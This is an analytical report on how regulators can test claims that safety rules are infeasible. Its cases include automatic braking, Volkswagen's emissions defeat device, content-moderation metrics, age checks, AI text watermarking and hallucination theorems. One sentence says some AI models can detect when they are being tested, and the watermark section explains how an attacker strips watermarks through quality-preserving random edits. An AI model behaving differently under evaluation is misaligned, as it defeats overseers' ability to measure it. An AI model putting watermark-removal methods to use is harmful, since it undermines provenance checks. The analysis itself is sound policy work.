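NHTSA had few automatic braking results for heavier vehicles, so it used ordinary brake tests, which showed that their brakes were more than strong enough. The Alliance pointed out that a human presses the pedal in those tests. They show that a heavy pickup can stop in the distance available, but not that an automatic system would detect the obstacle early enough to avoid hitting it.

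Manufacturers also have to make every car good enough. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 25 mph a car travels about 1.7 meters in that time, easily enough to turn a near miss into a collision. NHTSA answered that each manufacturer controls how much its own cars vary and has to allow for that variation under any safety standard. This is reasonable, but it means engineers must aim for a better result than the rule requires, and a prototype that only just passes is not enough.

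The regulator is responsible for variation in the test itself. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the court ruled that NHTSA could require undeveloped technology, in that case air bags and similar devices. But the carmakers won a delay because the agency had described its crash-test dummy too loosely, without specifying details such as the flexibility of the neck. The court told NHTSA to specify the dummy properly and then give the companies a reasonable time to comply. NHTSA had a stronger position in 2024 because it had specified the conditions of its braking tests in advance. It noted that nobody had identified a missing condition that would change the results.

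### Braking for no reason

A car that brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle can avoid every obstacle on a test track, but it would be dangerous on a highway. Carmakers warned that the rule would push them toward this kind of braking. To stop from a higher speed, the system must start braking earlier, when it is less clear whether the driver ahead will turn off or the pedestrian will step back. If the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, which is called a false positive, the car behind could run into it. The Alliance's simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction gave the system 0.35 seconds to react, less time than a human driver following behind would need.

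NHTSA called these warnings speculative. The companies had shown that a false stop could cause a crash but had produced no data showing that the rule would make false stops more common. NHTSA had no such data either and assumed in its cost-benefit analysis that the rate would stay the same. It argued that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, which left a lot of room for error, and that it could order recalls if particular models braked for no reason.

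The carmakers should have brought better evidence, since they have the driving data. But the two false-positive tests in the rule can't show how often cars would brake for no reason. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. If each car braked for no reason once in a million miles, no track test would reveal this, and there would be about three million false stops a year. Only records from cars on the road can measure a rate that low, and carmakers could collect them before 2029 because most new cars already have earlier versions of the system.

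### Whether the evidence or the policy changed

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The release gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how many models NHTSA tested, how often they hit the test target, or whether they did better than the 2024 models.

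NHTSA had also planned the two-year extension before announcing it. According to the law firm Sidley, the agency's spring 2025 regulatory agenda already included the extension, so that manufacturers would "have more time to achieve challenging aspects" of the standard. The government used nearly the same words in a March 2026 court filing, according to the account of the carmakers' lawsuit in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). That lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025, a month after the new administration ordered a review of pending rules. Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* treats the braking extension as one of several cases in which NHTSA pushed back dates set under the previous administration. In another, NHTSA postponed new tests for its safety ratings by a model year at the carmakers' request,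 but there the carmakers had a specific complaint that the agency had not published the procedures for one of the tests (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The proposed extension is weak evidence about the technology because the policy changed first. NHTSA had planned a two-year extension since 2025 and would probably have proposed one however the 2025 models performed. The extension may still be justified, since in 2024 NHTSA was predicting five years of progress from a few good results, and the carmakers had warned about high speeds from the start. The way to find out is to publish the share of 2025 models that avoided the target on every run, at each speed, by day and by night, alongside the same figures for 2023 and 2024. If the share has stopped rising, the carmakers' claim about the deadline becomes much stronger.

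Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and the industry had more than five years to comply. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence, because it includes systems that only just meet the 2016 promise. The group, an alliance of insurers and of consumer and safety organizations, makes a better point when it says that driverless cars also depend on automatic braking, and the same government department is hurrying them onto the roads. If driverless cars carry sensors too expensive for an ordinary family car, then the carmakers' objection is about cost, and they should state that cost.

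The delay would also do harm. Harris and colleagues cite NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If each model year of compliant cars would save about that many lives over its time on the road, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers keep improving their systems anyway. EPA limited this kind of harm in 1973 by setting interim standards for the extra year. The press release on braking mentions no interim standard, although the carmakers had more or less proposed one. NHTSA could keep the 2029 date, allow contact at up to 6 mph until 2031, and require no contact after that. The proposal is open for comment, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until NHTSA issues a final rule.

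### Air bags

NHTSA has reversed a rule after an election before. In 1977 it ordered carmakers to protect front-seat passengers with either air bags or automatic seat belts, which close by themselves. It expected air bags in about 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent, mostly of a kind that owners could easily detach. Under a new president, the agency concluded that the rule might no longer save many lives and canceled it.

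The insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. NHTSA had not even discussed requiring air bags, the obvious answer if detachable belts were the problem. The Court said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag and lost. It held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for dropping a rule, just as it must for making one. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reappraise a rule's costs and benefits. In the case of the braking proposal, the government may decide that it cares more about carmakers' costs than its predecessor did, but if it gives slow technical progress as its reason, it needs to show that progress has been slow.

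Air bags eventually reached every new car, but they posed a danger that the crash tests had missed. Early bags had to inflate fast enough to protect an average-sized man who was not wearing a seat belt. In low-speed crashes, a bag inflating that fast could kill a child or a small adult sitting too close. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths to air bags between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars built before 1998. Air bags saved far more people than they killed, but the deaths led regulators to change the tests so that manufacturers could use gentler bags.

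The Alliance cited this history in the braking dispute, arguing that NHTSA should fix false positives by changing the rule instead of recalling cars. NHTSA replied that the comparison fails because the old air bag standard required the dangerous force, whereas the braking rule does not require a car to stop for no reason. That distinction is sound only if carmakers can buy sensors good enough to meet the rule without false alarms. If they cannot, cars that meet the rule will brake for no reason as predictably as the early air bags injured children. Neither side has shown whether such sensors are available at a reasonable price.

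### Truck brakes that failed on the road

The industry's strongest case concerned heavy trucks. From 1975, NHTSA required new trucks with air brakes to stop within a set distance without leaving their lane or locking their wheels. In practice, manufacturers had to install antilock systems, which sense when a wheel is about to skid and briefly release its brake. They did, and trucks that could pass the test went on sale.

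Then truck operators began reporting that the systems were failing in service. In *Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978), a federal appeals court struck down the stopping-distance and wheel-lock requirements. The judges held that the standard was neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect, and that an unreliable antilock system could make a truck more dangerous than having no such system. NHTSA needed more convincing evidence from trucks in actual use before it could require the systems.

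The manufacturers had been selling compliant trucks for three years by then, so the rule was feasible on paper. But they had not achieved the last step in the table, performance in use, and success on the test track had hidden the problem. Enforcing the rule in 1975 was a wrong denial of the infeasibility claim, even though every new truck could comply.

NHTSA later did what the court had asked. Starting in the late 1980s, it followed 200 tractors with antilock brakes in working fleets for two years, and in 1995 it issued a new rule that applied to new tractors from 1997. The technology had improved a great deal by then, but a trial of that size would have been affordable in the early 1970s and might have revealed the faults before the whole industry had to buy the equipment.

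### Diesel cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars failed on the road by design, unlike antilock systems, whose makers had intended them to work. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesels in the United States that passed the official emissions tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of them with portable instruments on board and measured nitrogen oxides at roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit, although the same two cars met the limit in a California laboratory.

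In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, software that turned down the emission controls outside the test. The software detected laboratory tests from the steering, speed and length of the drive, and ran the controls fully only during them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Seven makers of heavy diesel engines had settled similar American charges in 1998.

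According to the statement of facts Volkswagen agreed to when it pleaded guilty in 2017, the cheating began when its engineers realized that they could not design a diesel that met the American limit and would attract enough buyers. Volkswagen never made this infeasibility claim to the regulator, though it was quite possibly true of the car the company wanted to sell. Meanwhile, its certificates looked like proof that a cheap, clean diesel was possible, so a rival that truthfully told EPA it could not build one would have seemed incompetent or dishonest.

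A regulator who uses one firm's product to refute another firm's claim should first test the product outside the official procedure. The West Virginia team did this with only three cars, some portable instruments and a few weeks of driving. One of the cars, a BMW X5, stayed at or below the emissions limit on most of its routes, so the limit was achievable on the road, at least in a large, expensive car that injected urea into its exhaust. European regulators added on-road tests with similar portable instruments in 2017. AI developers need an equivalent test, because some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

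## Choosing what to measure: disputes over content moderation

Content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break the law or a platform's rules, has no agreed unit of measurement. Carmakers and regulators argued for years about exhaust limits, but they agreed to measure exhaust in grams per mile. A company can truthfully call a content filter 99.9 percent accurate even if more than 99.9 percent of its alarms are false, so the same safeguard can look feasible on one measure and infeasible on another.

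### Recall, false positives and precision

| Measure | What it tells you | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How much of the unlawful material the filter finds | Unlawful items flagged ÷ all unlawful items |
| False-positive rate | How often the filter flags something harmless | Harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items |
| Precision | How far to trust a flag | Unlawful items flagged ÷ all items flagged |

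Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day and one in a million is unlawful. A filter with 90 percent recall will find 900 of the 1,000 unlawful messages. If its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, it will also flag about a million harmless ones. Its precision is

900 / (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.0009,

so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. In general, if *b* is the share of items that are unlawful (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate,

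precision = *br* / [*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is tiny, incorrect flags far outnumber correct ones even if *f* is small. The filter still classifies 99.9 percent of all messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would do better, at 99.9999 percent.

The same filter would work very well on posts that users had already reported. If a tenth of 10,000 reported posts were unlawful, it would find 900 of them and wrongly flag 9 lawful posts, a precision of 99 percent. So a vendor can test a filter on a set of posts that is half unlawful, report a precision of 99.9 percent, and tell the buyer almost nothing about how it would perform on ordinary messages. Filters that block harmful AI-generated images have the same problem if most requests are innocent.

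For half of the flags on the messaging service to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00009 percent, some 1,100 times lower. A rate that low is also hard to prove, because even if the filter made no mistakes in the test, the tester would need to run it on about 3.3 million harmless messages to be 95 percent confident of the result.

Whether a million false flags a day makes a safeguard infeasible depends on what happens to them. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, about 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts could check them all. A large platform can afford that. Facebook's *Hate Speech* (2020), a timeline of the company's efforts, mentions more than 35,000 people working on safety and security. But if the flagged messages are private, the reviewers will spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's messages.

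Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on how much the filter missed. A random sample of a million messages would contain, on average, one unlawful message. Companies therefore tend to publish figures about what they removed, because they can count it.

### Yahoo and the French auctions

In May 2000 a Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to "dissuade and make impossible" access to auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site, because displaying such objects in France is an offence. Yahoo's lawyers answered that identifying users by national origin and blocking them was technically impossible, according to The New York Times. The company also argued that any such system would be too expensive.

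Gomez appointed three experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), issued that November, reproduces their findings. They began with IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. France's association of internet providers told them that 20.57 percent of its members' connections used addresses that could not be identified as French, which left 79.43 percent that could. Its members served 87 percent of people who went online from home. Multiplying 79.43 percent by 87 percent gives 69 percent, and the experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users as French.

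Many of the other French users connected through AOL, whose addresses appeared to be in Virginia. Laurie and Wallon proposed asking anyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality, and estimated that the two methods together would filter nearly 90 percent of French users. Cerf objected that users could lie, that many would resent the question, and that those who deleted their cookies (the small files a site stores on a visitor's computer) would have to answer it on every visit. But he accepted the 70 percent figure at the hearing. The experts disagreed mainly about whether such a filter was good enough.

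The May order had required Yahoo to make access impossible, and all the experts agreed that no method could identify every French user. By that measure, Yahoo was right that it could not comply. Gomez decided that a filter that worked for most users would satisfy the order, and gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

The strongest evidence against Yahoo came from its own business, which already showed French advertisements to visitors from France on the auction site. When Yahoo dismissed the technology behind this as crude, Gomez replied that the company must then be either wasting its money or misleading its advertisers, and he believed neither. Yahoo would also learn where buyers lived when they gave a delivery address. The company had produced no convincing study of what the changes would cost.

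The 90 percent estimate was much weaker than the 70 percent one. Getting from 70 to 90 required two-thirds of the users with ambiguous addresses to declare themselves French, and the people who most wanted to see the auctions had the most reason to lie. The experts also gave no false-positive rate, although they noted that a foreigner could dial into a French provider and appear to be French. Yahoo barred Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001, so nobody found out how well the filter would have worked. The later American rulings, archived by the digital rights group EFF, were about free speech and jurisdiction.

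### Twitter's "magic algorithm"

In February 2016, when governments were pressing platforms to remove Islamic State propaganda, Twitter's post *Combating violent extremism* stated that there was no "magic algorithm" for identifying terrorist content. The post also said that Twitter was using its anti-spam tools to find suspicious accounts, which its staff then reviewed.

Those tools soon accounted for nearly all of Twitter's suspensions of terrorist accounts. In written answers to the US Senate, Twitter (2018) put their share at about a third in early 2016, though its policy director dated that figure to early 2015 in his testimony that same month, *Statement of Carlos Monje, Jr* (Monje 2018). The share was 74 percent in the second half of 2016 and 95 percent in the first half of 2017, when the company removed 299,649 accounts (Twitter 2017). Yet Monje repeated in his testimony that there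 was no magic algorithm.

The two statements are compatible. "Magic" doesn't specify a level of performance, so no result could have refuted the claim. Twitter also suspended three-quarters of the accounts in early 2017 before they had tweeted anything. Its tools had no tweets to analyze in those cases, so they must have relied on other signals, such as an account's resemblance to ones that Twitter had already suspended. Twitter may have been right that software could not reliably judge content, but it didn't need to solve that problem to remove hundreds of thousands of accounts. A regulator who had required nothing because of the 2016 statement would have wrongly granted an exemption.

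But the 95 percent is the share of suspended accounts that Twitter's own tools had found, not recall. Twitter would have removed 97 percent of terrorist accounts if there were 310,000 of them in early 2017, and 30 percent if there were a million. Removals had fallen by 20 percent since the previous six months, which could mean that fewer terrorists were opening accounts or that the tools were missing more of them.

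Twitter preferred the first explanation and later wrote that this activity was increasingly shifting away from its site. That would be a success for Twitter, but a smaller one for the public if the propaganda moved elsewhere. *Regulating terrorist content on social media*, a legal study, highlights this kind of displacement and argues that regulators have to look at social media as a whole.

### Facebook's 97 percent

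Facebook used a similar measure, which it called the proactive rate, for hate speech. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines it as the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it. The rate was 23.6 percent in late 2017, 51.9 percent in the third quarter of 2018, and 97 percent by the end of 2020. Facebook (2021) called this pace of improvement rare for a technology deployed on such a scale.

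In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, released thousands of the company's internal documents. TheWrap's *Facebook Whistleblower Is Ex-Product Manager* quotes one in which Facebook's researchers estimated that "we may action as little as 3-5 percent of hate" and about 0.6 percent of violence and incitement. According to Gizmodo Australia, the first figure dates from March 2021 and means that the posts Facebook's automated systems removed had generated 3 to 5 percent of all views of hate speech on the platform.

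Both figures can be correct. If 10,000 hateful posts appear on Facebook, its software might remove 388 and users might report 12 more that Facebook then removes, leaving 9,600 up. The proactive rate would be 388 of the 400 removed posts, or 97 percent, although Facebook had removed only 4 percent of the hateful posts. If Facebook ignored every user report, it would remove fewer hateful posts, but its proactive rate would rise to 100 percent.

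CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reports that Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US financial regulator, alleging that Facebook had misled investors. Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that are of hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 0.05 percent.

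Prevalence is a better measure of what users experience than the proactive rate, and it counts the posts that Facebook missed. A spokesman also fairly objected that the 3 to 5 percent figure left out posts that Facebook removed after human review or showed to fewer people. But Daily Maverick reports that the company declined to say how much hate speech it demoted, so outsiders could not work out a more complete figure. Low prevalence is also weak evidence that a filter works, because it would be just as low on a platform where hate speech was rare and nobody removed any.

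In the document most relevant to a feasibility dispute, a Facebook employee wrote that it would be "very difficult" to raise the automatic removal figure above 10 to 20 percent without a major change in strategy. This internal opinion deserves more weight than a complaint to a regulator. Still, part of the difficulty came from Facebook's own choice. Rosen explained that the company deletes a post automatically only when it is very confident, because otherwise it would remove posts by people describing or condemning the hate they had suffered. A lower threshold would increase recall but reduce precision. If a platform claims that it cannot remove more than 20 percent of hate speech automatically, the regulator should ask how many harmless posts it would have to delete to reach 40 percent.

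### Scanning encrypted messages

Yahoo, Twitter and Facebook could all see the material in dispute, but a service with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp or Signal, cannot read its users' messages because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 nevertheless allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a service to look for child sexual abuse material in private messages. Signal threatened to leave the UK, and WhatsApp said it would not weaken its encryption.

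Dozens of academics who work on security and cryptography supported the companies in an open letter in July 2023. They argued that nobody can keep a message secret from third parties while also reporting its contents to those parties. Most had no product to protect, so their agreement with the companies is strong evidence about what scanning does to security. But cryptographers have no special authority on whether catching more child abusers is worth the loss of security.

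Client-side scanning gets around encryption by checking images on the user's phone before the phone encrypts them. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would have compared photographs with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple's staff would have looked at an account only after about 30 matches. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

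Requiring many matches greatly reduces false alarms. If a user sends 20 harmless messages a day, the filter with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate will produce about seven false flags a year, but the chance of 30 or more is below one in a billion. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be for a parent who often sends pictures of a baby in the bath. A threshold of 30 also lowers recall, since an offender who sends 29 images escapes detection.

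Apple's design is a good answer to the companies if they claimed that nobody could scan messages on an encrypted service, but it doesn't answer the cryptographers. They object that even a scanner that made no mistakes would put software on every phone to report on its owner, and that a government could later order the company to search for something else. This objection is about harm to other goals, which neither recall nor precision measures. Apple shelved the plan in 2022 after criticism.

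The British government partly accepted the objection. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the tool met minimum standards of accuracy. But the Act is also partly technology-forcing, because it lets Ofcom order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find a suitable tool. A company could not refuse such an order on the grounds that no suitable tool exists yet.

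The standards do not specify how accurate a tool must be. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), which includes the draft standards it sent to the government in May, defines the false-positive rate but sets no maximum for it, and sets no minimum for recall. (CSEA is child sexual exploitation and abuse.) Instead, assessors grade the developer's evidence on each question, giving 5 points if it is robust, 1 if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. A tool needs 80 percent of the available points on performance metrics, so if there were five questions, the developer would need robust evidence on at least four. Ofcom also decided against mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

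The National Crime Agency, which investigates these offences, had asked for test data with an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal material. Ofcom did not require one, though it expects most of the material the tools analyse to be harmless. A fixed ratio matters less if developers publish recall and the false-positive rate, because anyone can then calculate precision for the real base rate. Ofcom also said that accreditation does not assess the risks of using a tool on an encrypted service. Ofcom would consider those risks when deciding whether to issue an order, so a tool could be accredited without anyone having tested the cryptographers' main objection.

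The final version, the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), came out on September 4. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools by mid-November. On November 16 Ofcom finalized separate rules, which it announced in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). These require large platforms to detect even new abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. Campaigners had wanted client-side scanning too, and Ofcom replied that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices.

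So Ofcom left client-side scanning out of the November rules because of a limit on its powers, rather than because of any measurement of a scanner. It can still order scanning under section 121. The new rules distinguish sensibly between the companies' objections. According to Martin, they will not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high cost or the need for a redesign is not a sufficient defense on its own. Ofcom also dropped a proposal to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it was highly confident only in the tools for detecting abuse images.

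### Age checks

Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 10, 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep these children off or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The companies said they would comply but warned that the law would be hard to enforce.

The government had commissioned a trial of the available technology beforehand. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products, ran the trial and reported in August 2025 that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, though no single method suited every case. The result is useful evidence against claims that age checks are impossible. But the company makes its money from the age-check industry, and products that work in a trial may do worse when millions of teenagers are trying to fool them.

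The trial also found that estimating age from a face was less certain close to the age limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a system's errors follow a bell curve and average 1.2 years. The system would stop 99 percent of children aged twelve and a half but let through 37 percent of those aged fifteen and a half. If the platform instead required an estimated age of 18, only 5 percent of the older group would get through, but 84 percent of people aged sixteen and a half, who are allowed to have accounts, would have to prove their age some other way. A single accuracy figure for all ages would hide these differences, and it would be close to 100 percent on a platform where nearly all users were 25.

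By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in a country with about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, which shows that the companies could identify a great many underage users once they had to. Like Twitter's suspensions, though, this figure counts what the companies removed. One child may have had accounts on several platforms and opened a new one the next day. The share of under-16s who still use an account would show whether the rule works, but researchers would have to measure it by surveying children or sending test users through the checks. The law doesn't set a target for that share, so a platform can comply while some children remain, but it can't justify doing little on the grounds that it can't catch every child.

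In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to keep children out, but some sites had not installed any age checks. Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 on September 4 for having none, plus £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks at the time of the fine. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, was meeting its duty to prevent children from seeing pornography. An inspector can see in minutes whether a site has an age check, but measuring how many children get past it requires a proper test.

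*June progress statement* (Kendall, 2026), a letter from the British technology secretary to Ofcom, goes further by announcing a ban on social media for children. Martin reports that Ofcom has postponed limits on how other users can comment on or record children's livestreams, because the proposed ban on under-16s would make them unnecessary. The limits would be unnecessary only for children the ban keeps off social media. If the age checks let through a third of 15-year-olds, those children will be livestreaming without the protections Ofcom had planned.

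## Proofs of impossibility about AI, and what they leave open

Some infeasibility claims about AI rest on mathematical theorems. A theorem is stronger evidence than a firm's word or a failed experiment, because no later invention can overturn it while its assumptions hold. But it rules out only what it states, and safety rules usually require something less. Before relaxing a rule because of a theorem, a regulator should ask four questions:

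1. Does the theorem rule out perfection, or the level that the rule requires?
2. What does the proof assume, and is that true of the firm's product?
3. Whom would the safeguard have to defeat, and is the rule meant to stop that person?
4. Could the firm meet the same rule by another method?

### Why a determined attacker can remove a watermark

A watermark in AI-generated text is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several would do equally well. Normally a random number determines which one it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match it more often than chance would explain.

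*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output much worse. The paper proves that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker can judge how well a text answers the prompt and can make small random changes that often leave it just as good. The proof also assumes that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other.

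The proof relies on the fact that only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt can carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would often flag unmarked text. An attacker who keeps making small changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, ends up with a more or less random good answer, which is probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key and doesn't have to preserve the meaning. If the task was to write an essay, any essay that would earn the same grade will do.

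Zhang and colleagues also tested this attack on three published watermarking schemes. Before the attack, marked texts scored on average 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above chance. Afterward, all three averages were below 1.645, the usual cutoff for a 5 percent false-positive rate, and another AI model judged the altered texts only slightly worse. None of the three was the exact scheme that Claude uses, but the theorem doesn't depend on which scheme is used.

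The assumptions are realistic and become more so as AI improves, because a model that can write a good answer can usually recognize one. They fail when a question has only one good answer, but then a watermark can't be hidden in the wording because there is no choice of words.

The theorem is a good reason to reject a rule requiring watermarks that no forger can ever remove, but it doesn't show that watermarking is useless. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks, which survive only specified kinds of change, can still identify copied text and make cheating harder. Many people who pass off AI text as their own will never try to remove the watermark.

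### How much text a detector needs

A simplified detector shows why the length of a text matters so much. Suppose that half of the word choices in ordinary text agree with the key by chance, compared with 60 percent in marked text. If *k* out of *n* choices agree, the score is

*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2).

This is the number of standard deviations above chance. For marked text it averages 0.2√*n*, which is 2.8 for 200 choices and 6.3 for 1,000. The table shows how often the detector would catch marked text if it is allowed to wrongly flag only one unmarked text in a million.

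| Free word choices | Caught if nobody edits the text | Caught if someone replaces half the words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 2,000 | more than 99.9% | 39% |

If the detector were allowed to wrongly flag one unmarked text in 20, it would catch 89 percent of the unedited 200-choice texts instead of 2.5 percent. But a teacher who used that cutoff on 1,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 50 students.

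These figures are illustrative, but Anthropic describes the same pattern in its own watermark. Detection works poorly on short passages, and less well on factual text and code, where often only one word is right. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a full rewrite will. The company's explanation gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how long a passage has to be to be detected reliably.

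Even a correct detection can mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark if Claude only tidied or translated it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves little for the mark to attach to, but confirms that translations carry it because Claude chooses every word. The watermark is therefore evidence of Claude's involvement, which is weaker than evidence of authorship.

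Another objection is that watermarks spoil the writing, but they don't have to. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that some critics think they must, by definition, because a watermark influences the choice of words. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite two schemes that, averaged over all possible keys, produce each text as often as the unmarked model would, or so nearly as often that no practical test could detect the difference. In practice, Google DeepMind, which published the method that Anthropic adapted, used it on some of its Gemini model's answers and found no statistically significant change in users' ratings.

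### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires marks to be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turned that phrase into specific measures. Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need both digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file, and an invisible watermark. The drafters accepted that, for now, no single technique is good enough for this material. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Very short text needs no mark. According to Uuk, the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

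The code requires marks to survive ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping and paraphrasing, to the extent technically feasible. The same qualification applies to deliberate attacks, where the most concrete duty is to assess how well the marks withstand them. The code therefore doesn't require the strong watermark that Zhang and colleagues proved impossible, and a provider can't use their theorem as a reason not to mark its output.

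A different weakness of the code is that it sets no numerical limits. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates", but until recognized benchmarks exist, they may test against their own. With the simplified detector above, a provider could truthfully report catching either 89 percent or 2.5 percent of 200-choice texts, depending on the cutoff. It would be better to make every provider publish its detection rate at the same false-positive rate, for several lengths of text, before and after a standard set of edits. Regulators could then see what is feasible and set a minimum.

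The code also lets providers restrict their plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because weak results could mislead the public. This is sensible while false accusations are a risk, but most people who receive a suspicious text then can't check it themselves.

A provider could also keep a log of what its model writes and compare suspicious texts with it. This could identify even a factual passage that leaves no room for a watermark. CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* reports that the first draft included logging or fingerprinting "where necessary". Under the final code, both are optional and neither can replace marking. Logs raise privacy problems, and checking against them would miss a text that someone had thoroughly rewritten. But the code allows other marking techniques if a provider proves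 that they work at least as well, so a provider who calls one technique infeasible still has to consider the others.

The European Commission says about 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. The signatures are good evidence that the largest developers think they can meet the code, but much weaker evidence that the marks will work, because a code without numbers is easier to sign.

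### Hallucination and "I don't know"

A language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that for any model a computer can run, there is some set of questions whose correct answers another program could produce, but on which the model will be wrong infinitely many times, however it was trained.

The proof uses diagonalization. It starts with a table that has a row for every model, at every stage of its training, and a column for every question. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as anything except model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as anything except model 2's, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to question n is instead defined to differ from the answers of models 1 through n, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

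The theorem rules out a model that would be right about everything in every possible world, including worlds designed to contradict it. No safety rule requires that. A regulator wants to know how often a model is wrong about, say, drug doses, and the theorem gives no figure for that. Even infinitely many errors may be harmless, because there are infinitely many possible questions and people will ask only a tiny fraction of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply, makes the same point in its title.

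Whether hallucination is unavoidable also depends on how it is defined. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct answer to each question, so a model that replies "I don't know" has usually hallucinated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, count only plausible falsehoods as hallucinations. They point out that a program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums on a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be very useful.

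Kalai and colleagues did prove a limit of their own, for base models, which have only learned to imitate a large body of text. It concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Leaving out some small terms, the result is

error rate ≥ *s* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from matching the text it learned from. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least 20 percent wrong. The facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many others never appeared at all. Later training can teach a model to abstain, which makes *δ* larger, and then the formula no longer guarantees errors.

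Abstaining can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on a test of factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
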